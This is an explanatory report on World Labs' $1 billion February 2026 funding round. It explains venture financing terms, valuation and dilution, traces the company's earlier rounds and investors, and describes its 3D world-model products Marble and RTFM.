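# World Labs' $1 billion funding round of February 2026 and its investors

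## World Labs and how a venture funding round works

World Labs, a San Francisco company that builds artificial intelligence models of three-dimensional space, announced on 18 February 2026 that it had raised $1 billion. World Labs (2026) named only six of the investors: the rival chipmakers AMD and Nvidia; Autodesk, which sells design software; Fidelity Management & Research, which runs mutual funds; Emerson Collective, the investment and philanthropic organisation of Laurene Powell Jobs; and Sea, a Singapore internet group. In September AMD agreed to buy the whole company for about $8.2 billion in AMD shares, according to TechNode's *AMD agrees to acquire Fei-Fei Li’s World Labs for $8.2 billion* (2026). It had completed the purchase by mid-November, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026).

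### What the company makes

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li started World Labs in early 2024 with Justin Johnson, Christoph Lassner and Ben Mildenhall. Its first product, Marble, turns text, photographs or video into a 3D scene that a user can explore. The company calls its goal spatial intelligence, meaning the ability to perceive, generate, reason about and act in three-dimensional space. In *From Words to Worlds*, Li gives everyday human examples, such as parking a car or catching a set of keys, and argues that world models are the way to give machines this ability. A world model is an AI model that represents an environment and can generate it, or predict how it looks and changes, as a viewer or agent moves and acts in it.

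A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns patterns in text and can output a correct sentence saying that a mug pushed off a table will fall. A world model learns patterns in space and time, and it outputs the scene itself or what happens next in it. From one photograph of the front of the mug, it should be able to show the back, and it should also be able to show where the mug goes if pushed. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) uses nearly the same example and adds a third task, planning the movement of a hand that picks the cup up. This task is harder than it sounds, and Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, lists what it involves in Associated Press' *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026): the geometry of the surroundings, the motion of the hand, and the contact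 between hand and cup.

People in the field use "world model" to mean different things. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start another company in this area, uses it for whatever lets an AI agent predict the consequences of its own actions. In its essay, World Labs sorts world models by what they output. Renderers output pictures for people to look at, simulators output geometry and physics that other software can compute on, and planners output actions for a robot or a program. According to the company, renderers are the furthest along commercially, while almost all robot demonstrations of planners have stayed inside tightly controlled laboratories. An investor in a world-model company may therefore be betting on film and game tools, robot training, or both, and those bets could take very different lengths of time to pay off.

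### How a start-up sells shares

Training large models costs a great deal of money well before there is much to sell. Start-ups in that position mostly raise the money by selling part of the company. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares, defines a funding round in its glossary as a set period in which a company takes money from several investors on similar terms (SEC, 2024). The company usually creates new shares and sells those, so the money goes to the company and not to the founders, who keep their existing shares.

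Founders and employees generally hold common shares, while the investors in a round usually get preferred shares, which carry extra rights. If someone buys the company, preferred shareholders are paid before common shareholders (the "liquidation preference"). They also get some protection if the company later sells shares at a lower price, votes on particular matters such as electing a director or approving a big transaction, and sometimes dividends. These terms are negotiable and can differ from one round to the next.

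One investor usually leads the round. The lead investor negotiates the share price and main terms with the founders, invests one of the larger sums, and often takes a board seat. The other investors then decide whether to invest at that price. This arrangement is customary but not legally required, and some rounds have two leads or no publicly named lead.

A company's first small round is typically called its seed round, and the rounds after it are called Series A, Series B, Series C and so on. According to the SEC glossary, Series A is commonly associated with a company that has its first customers and a proof of concept, Series B with one that is scaling up, and Series C with one preparing to list on a stock exchange. But no rule ties a letter to an amount of money or to the company's age or sales, and a well-known founder can raise more in a Series A than most companies ever raise in total.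 The letter identifies a class of shares, and Series A preferred shares may have different rights from Series B shares.

Extensions make a company's funding rounds harder to count. Some months after closing its Series A, a company may sell more Series A shares, perhaps at the old price, to investors who missed the first closing. Some journalists will call that sale a second round, and others will count it as part of the first. Sources disagree, for example, on how many rounds World Labs raised, and its February 2026 announcement referred only to "new funding", without giving the round a letter. A company that makes several private sales may also have to work out whether they legally count as separate offerings or a single one, a question lawyers call "integration".

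### Valuation and dilution

To set a price, the company and its investors agree on what the company is worth before the new money comes in. That figure is the pre-money valuation. The post-money valuation includes the new money:

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

new investors' share = new money ÷ post-money valuation

Suppose a company has 8 million shares, all held by its founders and staff, and raises $20 million at a pre-money valuation of $80 million. Each share costs $80 million ÷ 8 million = $10, so the $20 million buys 2 million new shares. The new investors then own 2 million of the 10 million shares, or 20%. This equals their $20 million investment divided by the $100 million post-money valuation.

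News reports often don't say whether a valuation is pre-money or post-money, which makes it easy to misjudge the investors' share. If the company raised $20 million "at an $80 million valuation" and the $80 million was post-money, the company was worth only $60 million beforehand and the investors got 25%. In the SEC glossary's example, $250,000 invested at a $1 million valuation buys 20% of a company if the valuation is pre-money and 25% if it is post-money.

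Suppose the company does well and, two years later, raises another $50 million at a pre-money valuation of $200 million. It has 10 million shares by then, so each costs $20, and the new investors get 2.5 million new shares.

| Holder | Shares | Stake after first round | Stake after second round | Value at $20 a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and staff | 8 million | 80% | 64% | $160 million |
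| First-round investors | 2 million | 20% | 16% | $40 million |
| Second-round investors | 2.5 million | none | 20% | $50 million |

The first investors' stake fell from 20% to 16% even though they sold no shares, which is called dilution. They still gained on paper, because the shares they bought for $20 million are now worth $40 million. Dilution hurts investors when the share price falls. If the company had raised the same $50 million at only $50 million pre-money, each share would have cost $5, the company would have issued 10 million new ones, and the first investors would own 10% of a company valued at $100 million. Their stake would be worth $10 million, half of what they paid. Anti-dilution terms in preferred shares, which this example leaves out, are meant for this situation. They may let the earlier investors convert their shares on better terms, or buy enough of the new round to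 keep their percentage.

The right to be paid first also protects investors if the company does badly. Suppose the company in the example has raised only its first round, and its preferred shares carry a "1X" preference, which lets holders in a sale either take back what they paid or convert to common shares and take their percentage. If a buyer pays $30 million for the company, the investors take their $20 million, and the founders and staff split the remaining $10 million despite owning 80% of the shares. If a buyer pays $300 million, the investors convert and take 20%, or $60 million. The two choices are worth the same at a sale price of $100 million, the post-money valuation at which the investors invested.

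Post-money valuations reported in headlines tend to overstate what a company is worth. They apply the price of the newest preferred share to every share in the company, including common shares, which lack its protections and so should be worth less. In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) used share terms from legal filings to value each class of share separately at 135 US "unicorns" (private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion). The reported post-money valuations were 48% above fair value on average, and for 14 companies they were more than double fair value. The 48% figure depends on the model used to price the shares, but reported valuations should still be too high under other models as long as the newest shares have the better terms.

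### Strategic and financial investors

A financial investor mainly wants to make a profit. The standard example is a venture fund, which pools other people's money, buys stakes in young companies, and waits for a sale or a stock-market listing. These funds typically last at least ten years, according to the SEC glossary. Their managers commonly take a share of the profits, so they care a lot about the price at which the fund sells its stakes. Andreessen Horowitz is a venture firm, and one of its partners, Martin Casado, takes part as an early investor in a discussion of World Labs in *Fei-Fei Li*, an episode of the firm's podcast (Li, Casado and Torenberg, 2025). Mutual fund managers such as Fidelity are also financial investors, but they tend to invest later, when the rounds are bigger.

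A strategic investor also wants a profit, but it hopes the start-up will help its own business too. It may want to sell the start-up chips, see the technology early, or be well placed to buy the whole company later. Autodesk, for example, put $200 million into World Labs and became an adviser to it, Singh (2026) reported for Reuters in *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding*. Frontier Enterprise's *World Labs musters $1 billion in fresh funds* adds that the two companies planned to collaborate closely on research and models. Large companies often invest through a corporate venture arm, a unit set up to buy stakes in start-ups, such as AMD Ventures. In *Investing in World Labs* (2026), AMD justifies its stake by arguing that the systems that matter most over the next decade will perceive, generate and interact with 3D environments.

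These labels describe motives, and an investor can have more than one. A corporate venture arm may have profit targets, and a venture firm may encourage the companies it backs to do business with one another. Start-ups don't sort their backers by type for the public, either. World Labs' *About Us* page has a single list of 20 names, which includes the venture firms a16z (Andreessen Horowitz) and NEA alongside Adobe, Cisco, Intel, Samsung and Temasek, an investment company owned by the government of Singapore.

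### What a private company can keep to itself

World Labs did not disclose a valuation in February 2026, and US law did not require it to. A company selling shares in the United States must either register the offering with the SEC, which means publishing its finances, or qualify for an exemption. Start-ups use the exemptions and sell mostly to institutions and wealthy individuals. These investors can ask for the figures privately and decline to invest if they don't get them, while everyone else has only partial information.

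A funding round may appear in the public record through Form D, a short notice to the SEC. According to the SEC's *What is Form D?*, companies that use the common exemptions from registration must file it within 15 days of the first sale, counted from when the first investor is irrevocably committed. The form gives the executives' names, the size of the offering, the amount sold so far and the number of investors, according to the glossary and a summary in the National Law Review. Neither source lists valuation. The figures can also become outdated, since a company need not amend the form merely because it has sold more shares or brought in more investors, according to the SEC's *Filing and Amending a Form D Notice* (2017). An offering that is still open after a year does need a new filing. A company that relies directly on Section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act, the general exemption for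 private placements, does not have to file Form D, so a missing form does not prove that no round took place.

Mutual funds' investments are easier to trace because the funds have to report what they own, including private shares, and put a value on it. Primack (2016), in *Fidelity Has Survived Its Unicorn Markdown Crisis*, recalls that when *Fortune* began writing about Fidelity's monthly valuations of Dropbox, Pinterest, Snapchat and Uber, the companies seemed surprised that the documents existed. The filings can be very detailed. One copied by CapEdge gives the purchase date (23 January 2024) and cost ($186,308) of Series C shares in a company called Akeana. A Fidelity fund listing shows a holding of SpaceX Series G shares valued at about $1.18 billion. If a fund also reports how many shares it has, anyone can work out a price per share. Calculating the company's valuation also requires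 its total number of shares, which is often unavailable.

Even the price per share that a fund reports is only its manager's estimate, and it may be out of date. *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds* found that funds changed their prices for private companies every 2.5 quarters on average, that prices varied between fund families, and that they jumped when a company raised a new round. A fund's report is therefore most informative just after a round, when the fund can use the new round's price.

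The last place to look is the accounts of publicly traded investors, which include Nvidia, AMD and Autodesk. They publish results every quarter, but they usually report their stakes in private companies as a combined figure unless one is big enough to matter to their own shareholders. Sometimes an investor announces the amount separately. Autodesk disclosed its $200 million investment, while World Labs' announcement didn't break down the round by investor.

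## The money raised in 2024 and how many rounds there were

World Labs said it raised a total of $230 million in 2024. It did not disclose how that sum divided into rounds or its valuation at each, so those details come from leaks to the press and from what the investors wrote. These accounts mostly agree on who invested, but disagree on the founding date and on the size and name of each round.

### The founders and the 2023 dinner

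Fei-Fei Li made her name with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images that helped computer vision programs identify objects reliably for the first time. She led AI at Google Cloud from 2017 to 2018 and is a professor at Stanford. World Labs is her second business, according to Reuters' *'AI godmother' Fei-Fei Li raises $230 million to launch AI startup*. The first was a dry cleaner's, which she borrowed money to buy for her parents while she was a student at Princeton, and where she worked at weekends. Brice (2024), in *‘Godmother of AI’ wants everyone to have a place in the tech*, reported that Li was at one point unsure whether she should be the one to run World Labs.

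In *What's In a World?*, Andreessen Horowitz's post explaining its investment, Casado and Wang (2024) call the other three founders giants in their fields. Justin Johnson earned his PhD in Li's lab, did some of the original work on style transfer (redrawing one picture in the style of another) and became a professor at the University of Michigan. Ben Mildenhall was first author of the paper on neural radiance fields (NeRF), a way to rebuild a 3D scene from photographs. Christoph Lassner developed Pulsar, a rendering program that came before Gaussian splatting (storing and drawing a 3D scene as many small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs).

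Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, had known Li for nearly two decades. They met around the time she arrived at Stanford as a new professor and he left to start a company, and she had advised his firm on AI many times since. Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies, traces World Labs to a dinner in early 2023 at which Casado encouraged Li and Johnson to combine computer vision, graphics and interactive world modelling. Casado and Wang recall that Li approached the firm that year and said it was time to solve the world-model problem. Li and Johnson then recruited Lassner and Mildenhall, according to Contrary. Rubloff mentions in *World Labs Announced* that Mildenhall left Google in late 2023, which fits this order of events. Andreessen Horowitz had therefore been discussing the idea with Li for months before World Labs existed.

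### January, April or September?

World Labs was about eight months old when it came out of secrecy in September 2024. Rubloff, who edits a news site on 3D capture, dates the company to early January 2024 at the latest, and Contrary's history of it also starts in January. Reuters was writing about it by May. Some accounts give September as the founding date, perhaps because World Labs announced its formation and its funding together in a blog post on 13 September, as PYMNTS's *World Labs raises 230 million to build spatially intelligent AI* recounts.

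April 2024 is better supported. Eulerpool's *Stanford Professor Fei-Fei Li Founds Billion-Dollar Startup*, which retells a *Financial Times* story, says the newspaper got that date from three people familiar with the matter. Contrary also gives April, in a passage about the company's valuation, but doesn't explain the conflict with its own earlier date. Perhaps the founders set up the company in January and took their first outside money in April, and some people date the company from that funding. Nobody involved has confirmed this, but "early 2024" is about right either way.

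### The spring and summer financings

The first round probably closed in April or May 2024. TechCrunch's *NEA led a $100M round into Fei-Fei Li's new AI startup* puts that year's two rounds two months apart, and the second was public by mid-July. Andreessen Horowitz and Radical Ventures, a Toronto venture firm where Li was a scientific partner, both invested in the first round, according to Best of AI's 2024 summary of the TechCrunch article. The amount never became public. Contrary reports an initial valuation of $200 million in April, presumably from this round.

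The second round became public on 17 July, when the *Financial Times* reported that World Labs had already raised money twice and that investors valued it at more than $1 billion. Li did not respond to the newspaper, and Andreessen Horowitz and Radical declined to comment, so the figures come from unnamed sources. Retellings of the report differ on how much was raised. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li reportedly raises $100M for new spatial intelligence startup* (2024), the company raised about $100 million over both rounds together. According to Eulerpool's version, which relies on one source, it raised about $100 million in the latest round alone. Eulerpool is probably right, because TechCrunch, which had several sources of its own, also reported a $100 million round, led by the US venture firm New Enterprise Associates (NEA).

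Contrary describes the rise in World Labs' valuation from $200 million to more than $1 billion as fivefold. If both figures are post-money valuations, the second includes the new cash, which Contrary puts at $130 million, so the shares themselves probably gained a little less. If the company was worth exactly $1 billion after the second financing, it was worth $870 million before it, and each existing share had risen to about 4.35 times its earlier value ($870 million ÷ $200 million), ignoring any new shares set aside for staff. That is still a very large gain for a few months in which the company had nothing to sell. The press accounts offer no explanation beyond investors' appetite for AI companies after ChatGPT.

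Contrary's amounts also look odd next to its valuations. If the second financing raised $130 million of the $230 million total, the first raised $100 million. At a $200 million valuation, that would have bought half the company if the valuation was post-money, or a third if it was pre-money. Founders with several famous investors interested would not normally give up so much in a first round. If the second financing raised $100 million, as the press reported, the first would have raised $130 million and bought an even larger share.

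Either the $200 million valuation is wrong, or the first financing was well under $100 million and more money came in later than the July reports suggested. The second explanation wouldn't be unusual, because a company can keep adding investors to a round for months. If the first investors bought 20% of the company at a post-money valuation of $200 million, they paid $40 million, and the other $190 million would have arrived between the summer and the September launch.

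### The launch and the investors

World Labs introduced itself to the public on 13 September 2024. It had 20 employees, according to Reuters, so it had raised more than $11 million per employee. The company declined to give Reuters a valuation. In July, SiliconANGLE had guessed that much of the money would go to AI infrastructure, since developing an advanced model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

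Three venture firms, Andreessen Horowitz, NEA and Radical, led the funding. Verdict's *World Labs raises 230m funding* names the partners responsible as Casado and Sarah Wang of Andreessen Horowitz, Scott Sandell of NEA, and Jordan Jacobs of Radical. The three may be listed together only because the article combines the leads of two separate financings, since TechCrunch reported that NEA led the second. However, NEA's lawyers describe all three firms as co-leads of the "latest funding" in Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents NEA as Co-Lead Investor in Funding for AI Startup*. If they mean the second financing, Andreessen Horowitz and Radical bought shares at both the lower and the higher price.

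Several corporate venture arms also invested. Reuters lists three that belong to chipmakers: Nvidia's NVentures, AMD Ventures and Intel Capital. Verdict adds two that belong to software companies, Adobe Ventures and Databricks Ventures, as well as a firm called Shinrai Investments. Nvidia and AMD had therefore been shareholders for well over a year when they appeared in the February 2026 announcement.

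The individual backers were mostly prominent people in technology. Contrary lists Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce; Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn; Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean. Hemmadi (2024), in *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li’s World Labs raises US$230M*, also names the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and Foley & Lardner mention the actor Ashton Kutcher. None of these accounts reports how much any one person or company invested, and a fairly small investment can be enough to get onto such a list. The names are therefore good evidence of Li's standing in the field, but much weaker evidence about whether $1 billion was a sensible price.

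### Andreessen Horowitz's argument for investing

When Casado and Wang published their case on launch day, outsiders had no product to judge. The first entry about generated 3D worlds in *Research & Insights*, World Labs' list of its publications, dates from December 2024.

Casado and Wang begin by arguing that language models had changed computing because they are so general. One kind of model can hold a conversation, help with code and produce creative writing. But people also reason about space, and begin to do so long before they learn to speak. Image and video generators had made a start on spatial reasoning, but none was as general as a language model. They could not produce a true 3D representation that a person could walk through and build on, and that a computer could use to reason about physics and cause and effect.

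Casado and Wang say nobody had built such a model because it is very hard and requires solving problems in data, graphics and AI, which are adjacent but separate fields. World Labs had founders who were leaders in each, including Li, who had experience in data from ImageNet, and Mildenhall and Lassner, who had worked in graphics. If the team succeeded, the model would have immediate uses in design, games, visual effects, and virtual and augmented reality. It would be used in robotics later, once the hardware was good enough.

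Casado and Wang call the team the most critical part of the case, which is reasonable for a company with nothing to sell. The founders' research records are strong, and they are the part of the case that an outsider can most easily check. But they are better evidence that the founders could build a world model than that customers would pay enough for one to justify the price. Casado and Wang offer no sales forecast or valuation, nor any reason why a start-up would succeed before Google or Nvidia. Their comparison with language models is also weaker than it looks, because language models became general by learning from an enormous stock of text that people had already written, and there is no comparable stock of 3D scenes. Casado and Wang concede that data is one of the key problems, but again offer Li as the answer.

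The firm had a financial interest in World Labs looking promising. Casado also began working part-time from the World Labs offices, partly to learn from the researchers and partly to help the company balance deep research against making a product, a problem he had faced when he went from his PhD to his own start-up. Contrary describes him as assisting with both research and product development. Working in the building lets him see progress and setbacks that other investors hear about later, if at all, which is useful when the next round comes. It also makes him a less independent judge of the company. When Cisco invested in November 2025, its press release quoted him, alongside Li, praising World Labs.

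### Cisco, and the investors who joined quietly

Cisco (2025) announced on 20 November that its venture arm, Cisco Investments, was investing in World Labs. The announcement gave no amount, valuation or series letter. Cisco later corrected it by deleting the last sentence of the first paragraph, without giving a reason. A copy of what appears to be the original text describes the deal as World Labs' largest strategic investment to date. If so, Cisco had invested more than Nvidia, AMD or any other corporate backer had by then. But Cisco withdrew the claim, so it's a poor basis for estimating the amount.

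The totals did not include Cisco's money either. In December 2025, Contrary still listed World Labs at $230 million over two rounds, and SiliconANGLE's *Fei-Fei Li’s World Labs reportedly raising funding at $5B valuation* (2026) gave the same total in late January. The simplest explanation is that the amount was undisclosed, so nobody could add it. Cisco may have bought into the 2024 financing late, invested early in the round that World Labs announced three months later, or made a separate purchase.

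Of the 20 backers on World Labs' own list, eight are named in reports of the 2024 funding, and Cisco joined in 2025. Another four (Autodesk, Emerson Collective, Fidelity and Sea) first appear in the February 2026 announcement. It is unclear whether Salesforce invested in 2024. *World Labs*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Küre Ansiklopedi, lists Salesforce Ventures as a backer and gives the total raised "as of 2024" as $230 million. The better-documented reports from that year name Benioff but not Salesforce, and he may have invested his own money.

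That leaves six investors with no known joining date: ADIC, Samsung, Sanabil, Sound, Temasek and Zoom. Sound is probably Sound Ventures, which Kutcher co-founded, and if so, it may well have joined with him in 2024. The other five could have joined at any point. Some of them may well have joined in the February round, since it had unnamed investors, but this is a guess.

### How many rounds?

TechCrunch counted two rounds before the launch in the summer of 2024, and Silicon UK's *Pioneering Researcher Raises $230m For ‘Spatial’ AI Start-Up* gave the same count in September. Contrary also counts two, but calls the second a "Series A extension" and dates it to September. AMD wrote in March 2026 that it had first invested in World Labs in the company's "Series B".

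Most likely, AMD and Nvidia both bought shares in World Labs' second financing, which AMD calls the Series B and Contrary calls the Series A extension. AMD Ventures was already on the list of backers at the September 2024 launch, so the round AMD calls the Series B had happened by then. Contrary places Nvidia's venture arm, NVentures, which was on the same list, in the Series A extension.

AMD's name is more believable than Contrary's. AMD owned the shares and should have known their class, although it was writing a promotional blog post and could have been careless. Contrary's label also doesn't fit well with its own numbers, because an extension is normally priced at or near the original round, and here the price had risen at least fourfold.

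Business databases are less helpful. Salestools' *World Labs* (2024) labels the latest round "Series A" and gives only the $230 million total. TexAu's *World Labs* lists a $230 million "Series D" that closed on 13 September 2024, which would be very strange for a company about eight months old. TexAu also puts the company's founding in 2023. Both entries seem to treat the total announced at the launch as a single round, as Verdict's news report did.

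| Date | Amount | Label | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Unknown | None in press reports | $200 million | Contrary for the valuation |
| Summer 2024 (reported 17 July) | About $100 million | Probably AMD's "Series B" | Above $1 billion | TechCrunch, Eulerpool |
| September 2024 (probably the summer financing under another name) | $130 million | "Series A extension" | Above $1 billion | Contrary |
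| 13 September 2024 (total so far) | $230 million | "Series A" in Salestools, "Series D" in TexAu | Undisclosed | Reuters |
| 20 November 2025 | Undisclosed | None | Undisclosed | Cisco |
| 18 February 2026 | $1 billion | None | Undisclosed | World Labs |

The best-supported count is three rounds, two in 2024 and one in February 2026. Counting Cisco's investment as a separate round makes four, and counting the whole $230 million as one round, as Verdict does, makes two. World Labs has not settled the question, and the February 2026 announcement is the only one about funding in its list of news and publications.

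None of these accounts cites a Form D filed under the company's legal name, World Labs Technologies, Inc. If one exists, it would give the date of the first sale and the amount sold by the time of filing, which could show how the $230 million was split. Form D has no field for series letters, so the company's certificate of incorporation would be more useful for settling the argument over them. US start-ups file it with the state in which they incorporate, and it normally lists each series of preferred shares and its original price.

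## What World Labs had built by the start of 2026

By the February 2026 round, World Labs was selling subscriptions to Marble and had shown a second model, RTFM, that works very differently. Investors could try both and see that the worlds were fairly small and that almost nothing in them moved.

### The first scenes, December 2024

World Labs put its first demonstration online on 2 December 2024, according to its list of publications. Visitors could move around a set of scenes in a web browser with a keyboard and mouse, and change the lighting or depth of field. World Labs had made each scene from a single 2D image generated with tools such as Midjourney and DALL-E, according to The Decoder's *AI startup creates walkable 3D worlds from single photos, with limitations*.

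Visitors could move only a few virtual metres before they hit an invisible barrier, and some objects merged into one another. Visitors could not submit their own pictures, and World Labs had published no benchmark results, so outsiders saw only scenes that the company had picked. Those scenes were weak evidence of how well the system worked on other pictures.

World Labs argued in a post, quoted in Entrepreneur's *‘Something Previously Impossible’*, that generating in 3D rather than making flat images or video "improves control and consistency". A viewer can easily check the claim about consistency by looking away from something in a scene and then looking back.

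### Why a stored scene stays the same

A generated scene is spatially consistent, or "spatially cohesive" in AMD's words, if it keeps the same layout and objects when a viewer sees it from another angle or comes back to it. For example, if a viewer in a generated office turns away from a desk with a red lamp on it and later turns back, the same lamp should still be on the desk.

The simplest kind of video world model draws each new frame from the last few frames and the viewer's latest key press. While a viewer in an office looks at a lamp on a desk, the model can copy the lamp from recent frames. If the viewer turns to face the door, the last frame showing the lamp drops out of the model's input after some seconds. When the viewer turns back, the model has nothing to copy. Offices in its training videos usually contained desks and lamps, so it will probably draw a desk, but the lamp may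 have changed color or disappeared. Oasis, a Minecraft-like AI game from the start-ups Decart and Etched, had this problem in 2024. The Decoder noted that players who turned around could find themselves somewhere else.

World Labs' system generates the lamp once and saves it at a fixed position in a 3D scene. The computer then calculates every view from the same saved objects, so the lamp will still be red if the viewer turns away and looks back an hour later.

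But the file preserves mistakes too. If the system has fused a chair to the wall, the chair will stay fused from every angle, so a consistent scene can still be a bad one. The system also has to generate everything before the viewer enters the scene, whereas a video model can keep generating new places. This is probably why the 2024 scenes had barriers a few metres out, where the generated space ended.

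### Gaussian splatting

Studios traditionally store a 3D scene as a mesh, a surface made of small polygons that artists shape and paint by hand. The 2020 NeRF paper by Mildenhall and his colleagues replaced the mesh with a neural network. Given a point in space, the network outputs a colour and an opacity. The results look realistic, but drawing one pixel is slow because the network must run at many points along the line of sight. The 2023 paper on 3D Gaussian splatting by Bernhard Kerbl and colleagues kept NeRF's way of blending colours but replaced the network with a long list of blobs, which a graphics chip can draw quickly. World Labs' models build on this technique, according to Contrary Research.

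Each blob has a position, a shape, a colour and an opacity, which runs from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). The shape is a stretched ball, so a wide, flat blob can cover part of a wall and a long, thin one can follow a cable. The blobs are called "Gaussian" because their density follows a bell curve. They are densest at the centre and fade towards the edges, so neighbouring blobs blend without visible seams.

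To colour a pixel, the computer follows the line of sight through it, finds the blobs on that line, and sorts them from nearest to farthest. It then applies this rule:

C = Σᵢ cᵢ aᵢ Πⱼ<ᵢ (1 − aⱼ)

C is the pixel's final colour, cᵢ is the colour of blob i, and aᵢ is that blob's opacity at this pixel, which is lower if the line passes near the blob's edge. The product at the end multiplies together (1 − a) for every blob in front of blob i, and gives the fraction of blob i's light that gets past them. With three blobs the rule becomes:

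C = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂(1 − a₁) + c₃a₃(1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Suppose the line of sight passes through a thin red curtain, then a green leaf, and ends at a solid blue wall.

| Blob | Opacity | Fraction that gets past the blobs in front | Contribution to the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red curtain | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Green leaf | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Blue wall | 1 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 |

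The pixel is 50% red, 20% green and 30% blue, a dull purple. If the viewer steps sideways and sees the leaf past the edge of the curtain, the red blob is no longer in the line of sight. The leaf then contributes 40% and the wall 60%, so the pixel turns blue-green, although the three blobs have not changed.

People normally use splatting to rebuild real places. According to Starling Lab (2026), a research centre at Stanford, the software starts from dozens or hundreds of photographs or video frames and adjusts the blobs until the views they produce match those images. World Labs wanted a whole scene from one picture, so its model has to invent whatever the picture leaves out. The company has not explained in detail how Marble does this. *WorldGen* (2025), a paper on a competing system from Meta, makes what it calls a reasonable guess that Marble is "view-based", meaning that it generates pictures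 of the scene from several positions and builds the 3D version from those.

### Larger worlds, September 2025

World Labs opened a limited test version of Marble on 16 September 2025. Anyone could look around the finished worlds, but only people admitted to the test could make new ones from text or an image. World Labs' *Generating Bigger and Better Worlds* (2025) described the worlds as bigger than before, with more styles and cleaner geometry. It also promised "no time limits, no morphing, no inconsistency", which is believable for a stored scene, for the reasons above.

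A single Marble world was still about the size of a room, though users could join several together. The model handled places better than individual objects, and World Labs said it was not designed for animals or people. When an outside tester gave Marble a picture of a modern office, it added tables and conference rooms that the picture did not show, according to TechTalks' *World Labs lays out its vision for world models* (2025).

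### RTFM, October 2025

A month later World Labs released a research preview of RTFM (Real-Time Frame Model), a neural network that takes in one or more pictures of a place and generates the next picture as the viewer moves. Because this video model stores no 3D scene, it needed another way to keep a record of what was behind the viewer.

Fixing this by giving the model every earlier frame quickly requires too much computation. World Labs' *RTFM* (2025) estimates that a simple design producing 4K video at 60 frames a second would have to generate over 100,000 tokens (the small chunks of data that such models process) every second. To remember an hour of exploring, it would have to take well over 100 million tokens into account. Each new frame would also need more computation than the last, because the model would have one more frame to look back at.

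RTFM instead records the camera's position and direction for every frame. When the viewer turns back to the desk, the program looks up earlier frames from nearby positions, including some that show the red lamp, and gives the model only those. This keeps the number of frames to process manageable however long the visit lasts. World Labs calls this "context juggling" and says users can explore forever without the model forgetting the world.

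That promise is harder to keep with RTFM than with Marble. RTFM has the right pictures to copy from, but it has to redraw the lamp each time, and its design doesn't guarantee that the result will be correct. But it can show effects that are difficult to build by hand, such as reflections and shadows, which it learned by training on video. World Labs expects larger versions to keep improving.

RTFM ran on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, at what World Labs called "interactive framerates", though the company gave no figure. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced two months earlier, ran at 24 frames a second in 720p, according to Contrary Research. A finished Marble world runs in the user's browser, which costs World Labs little or nothing, while RTFM needs an expensive chip for as long as someone is exploring. The company did not settle on one approach. Its September 2026 model, Atlas,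 works on both image frames and depth maps and can output splats, according to World Labs.

### Marble's public release

Marble opened to everyone on 12 November 2025. By then it accepted text, single images, sets of images showing different sides of a place, short videos and rough 3D layouts. With Chisel, an experimental tool, users could set the layout with boxes and walls, then describe the style in words. World Labs' *Marble* (2025) gives the example of a plain arrangement of blocks becoming a modern art museum. Users could also remove or swap objects, extend a world once into an area they selected, and join worlds together.

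Users could export finished worlds from Marble as splats, meshes or video. The full version of a world had 2 million splats and a lighter one had 500,000, according to Radiance Fields' *World Labs Formally Launches Marble, A Generative World Model*. If each splat takes 14 numbers (three for position, three for size, four for rotation, three for colour and one for opacity) and each number takes four bytes, the full version is about 112 megabytes before compression. A desktop computer can handle a file that size, but it is large for a phone. The files worked with the game engines Unreal and Unity and the 3D programs Blender and Houdini, and users could view worlds on Apple's and Meta's headsets.

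Marble had a free plan and paid plans at $20, $35 and $95 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *World Labs launches Marble, a commercial world model* (2025). Each plan includes credits that users spend to generate or edit something. The free plan covers up to four worlds, according to World Labs' *Subscriptions & billing*.

*From Prompts to Worlds* (Pyae, 2026) is the best independent account of what Marble was like to use. Pyae watched 24 people build worlds with it, most of them students with little experience of virtual reality. They found it easy to get the theme and mood they wanted but hard to control the layout. One asked for a single table, some sofas and three people sitting down, and did not reliably get the numbers requested. A world usually took 8 to 16 minutes to generate, and a few took more than 30, so people were reluctant to try small changes. Some also had trouble finding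 the text box. The study probably makes Marble look harder to control than it was, because Pyae allowed only text prompts, which ruled out Chisel, the tool World Labs had built to give users control over layout.

World Labs' last release before the round was the World API, on 21 January 2026, which let other companies' software request worlds from Marble automatically. *Announcing the World API* (World Labs, 2026) says architects' early ideas could become explorable "in seconds", far less than Marble's 8 to 16 minutes. World Labs may have had a faster version of the model by then, or may have overstated its speed.

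### Consistent geometry without physics

A world can lack physics even if every object stays in place. The blobs that make up a mug have no weight, and an ordinary splat file doesn't mark them as parts of a mug, so nothing would happen if a user tried to push the mug off its table. The Decoder reported that the 2024 scenes followed basic physics rules, but nothing in those scenes moved, so this can't mean much more than that the walls and floors looked solid.

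World Labs' 2024 system left physics, characters and game rules to other programs, while Google's Genie 2 generated movement as well as pictures, according to the article *Game Worlds on Tap*. Marble could export a simplified "collider" mesh, which marks the solid surfaces for a physics program. A robotics company could therefore generate a copy of a robot's surroundings and load it into a simulator, a use described in SiliconANGLE's *World Labs closes $1B investment backed by Nvidia, AMD and Autodesk* (2026). The simulator would still need data on each object's weight and friction.

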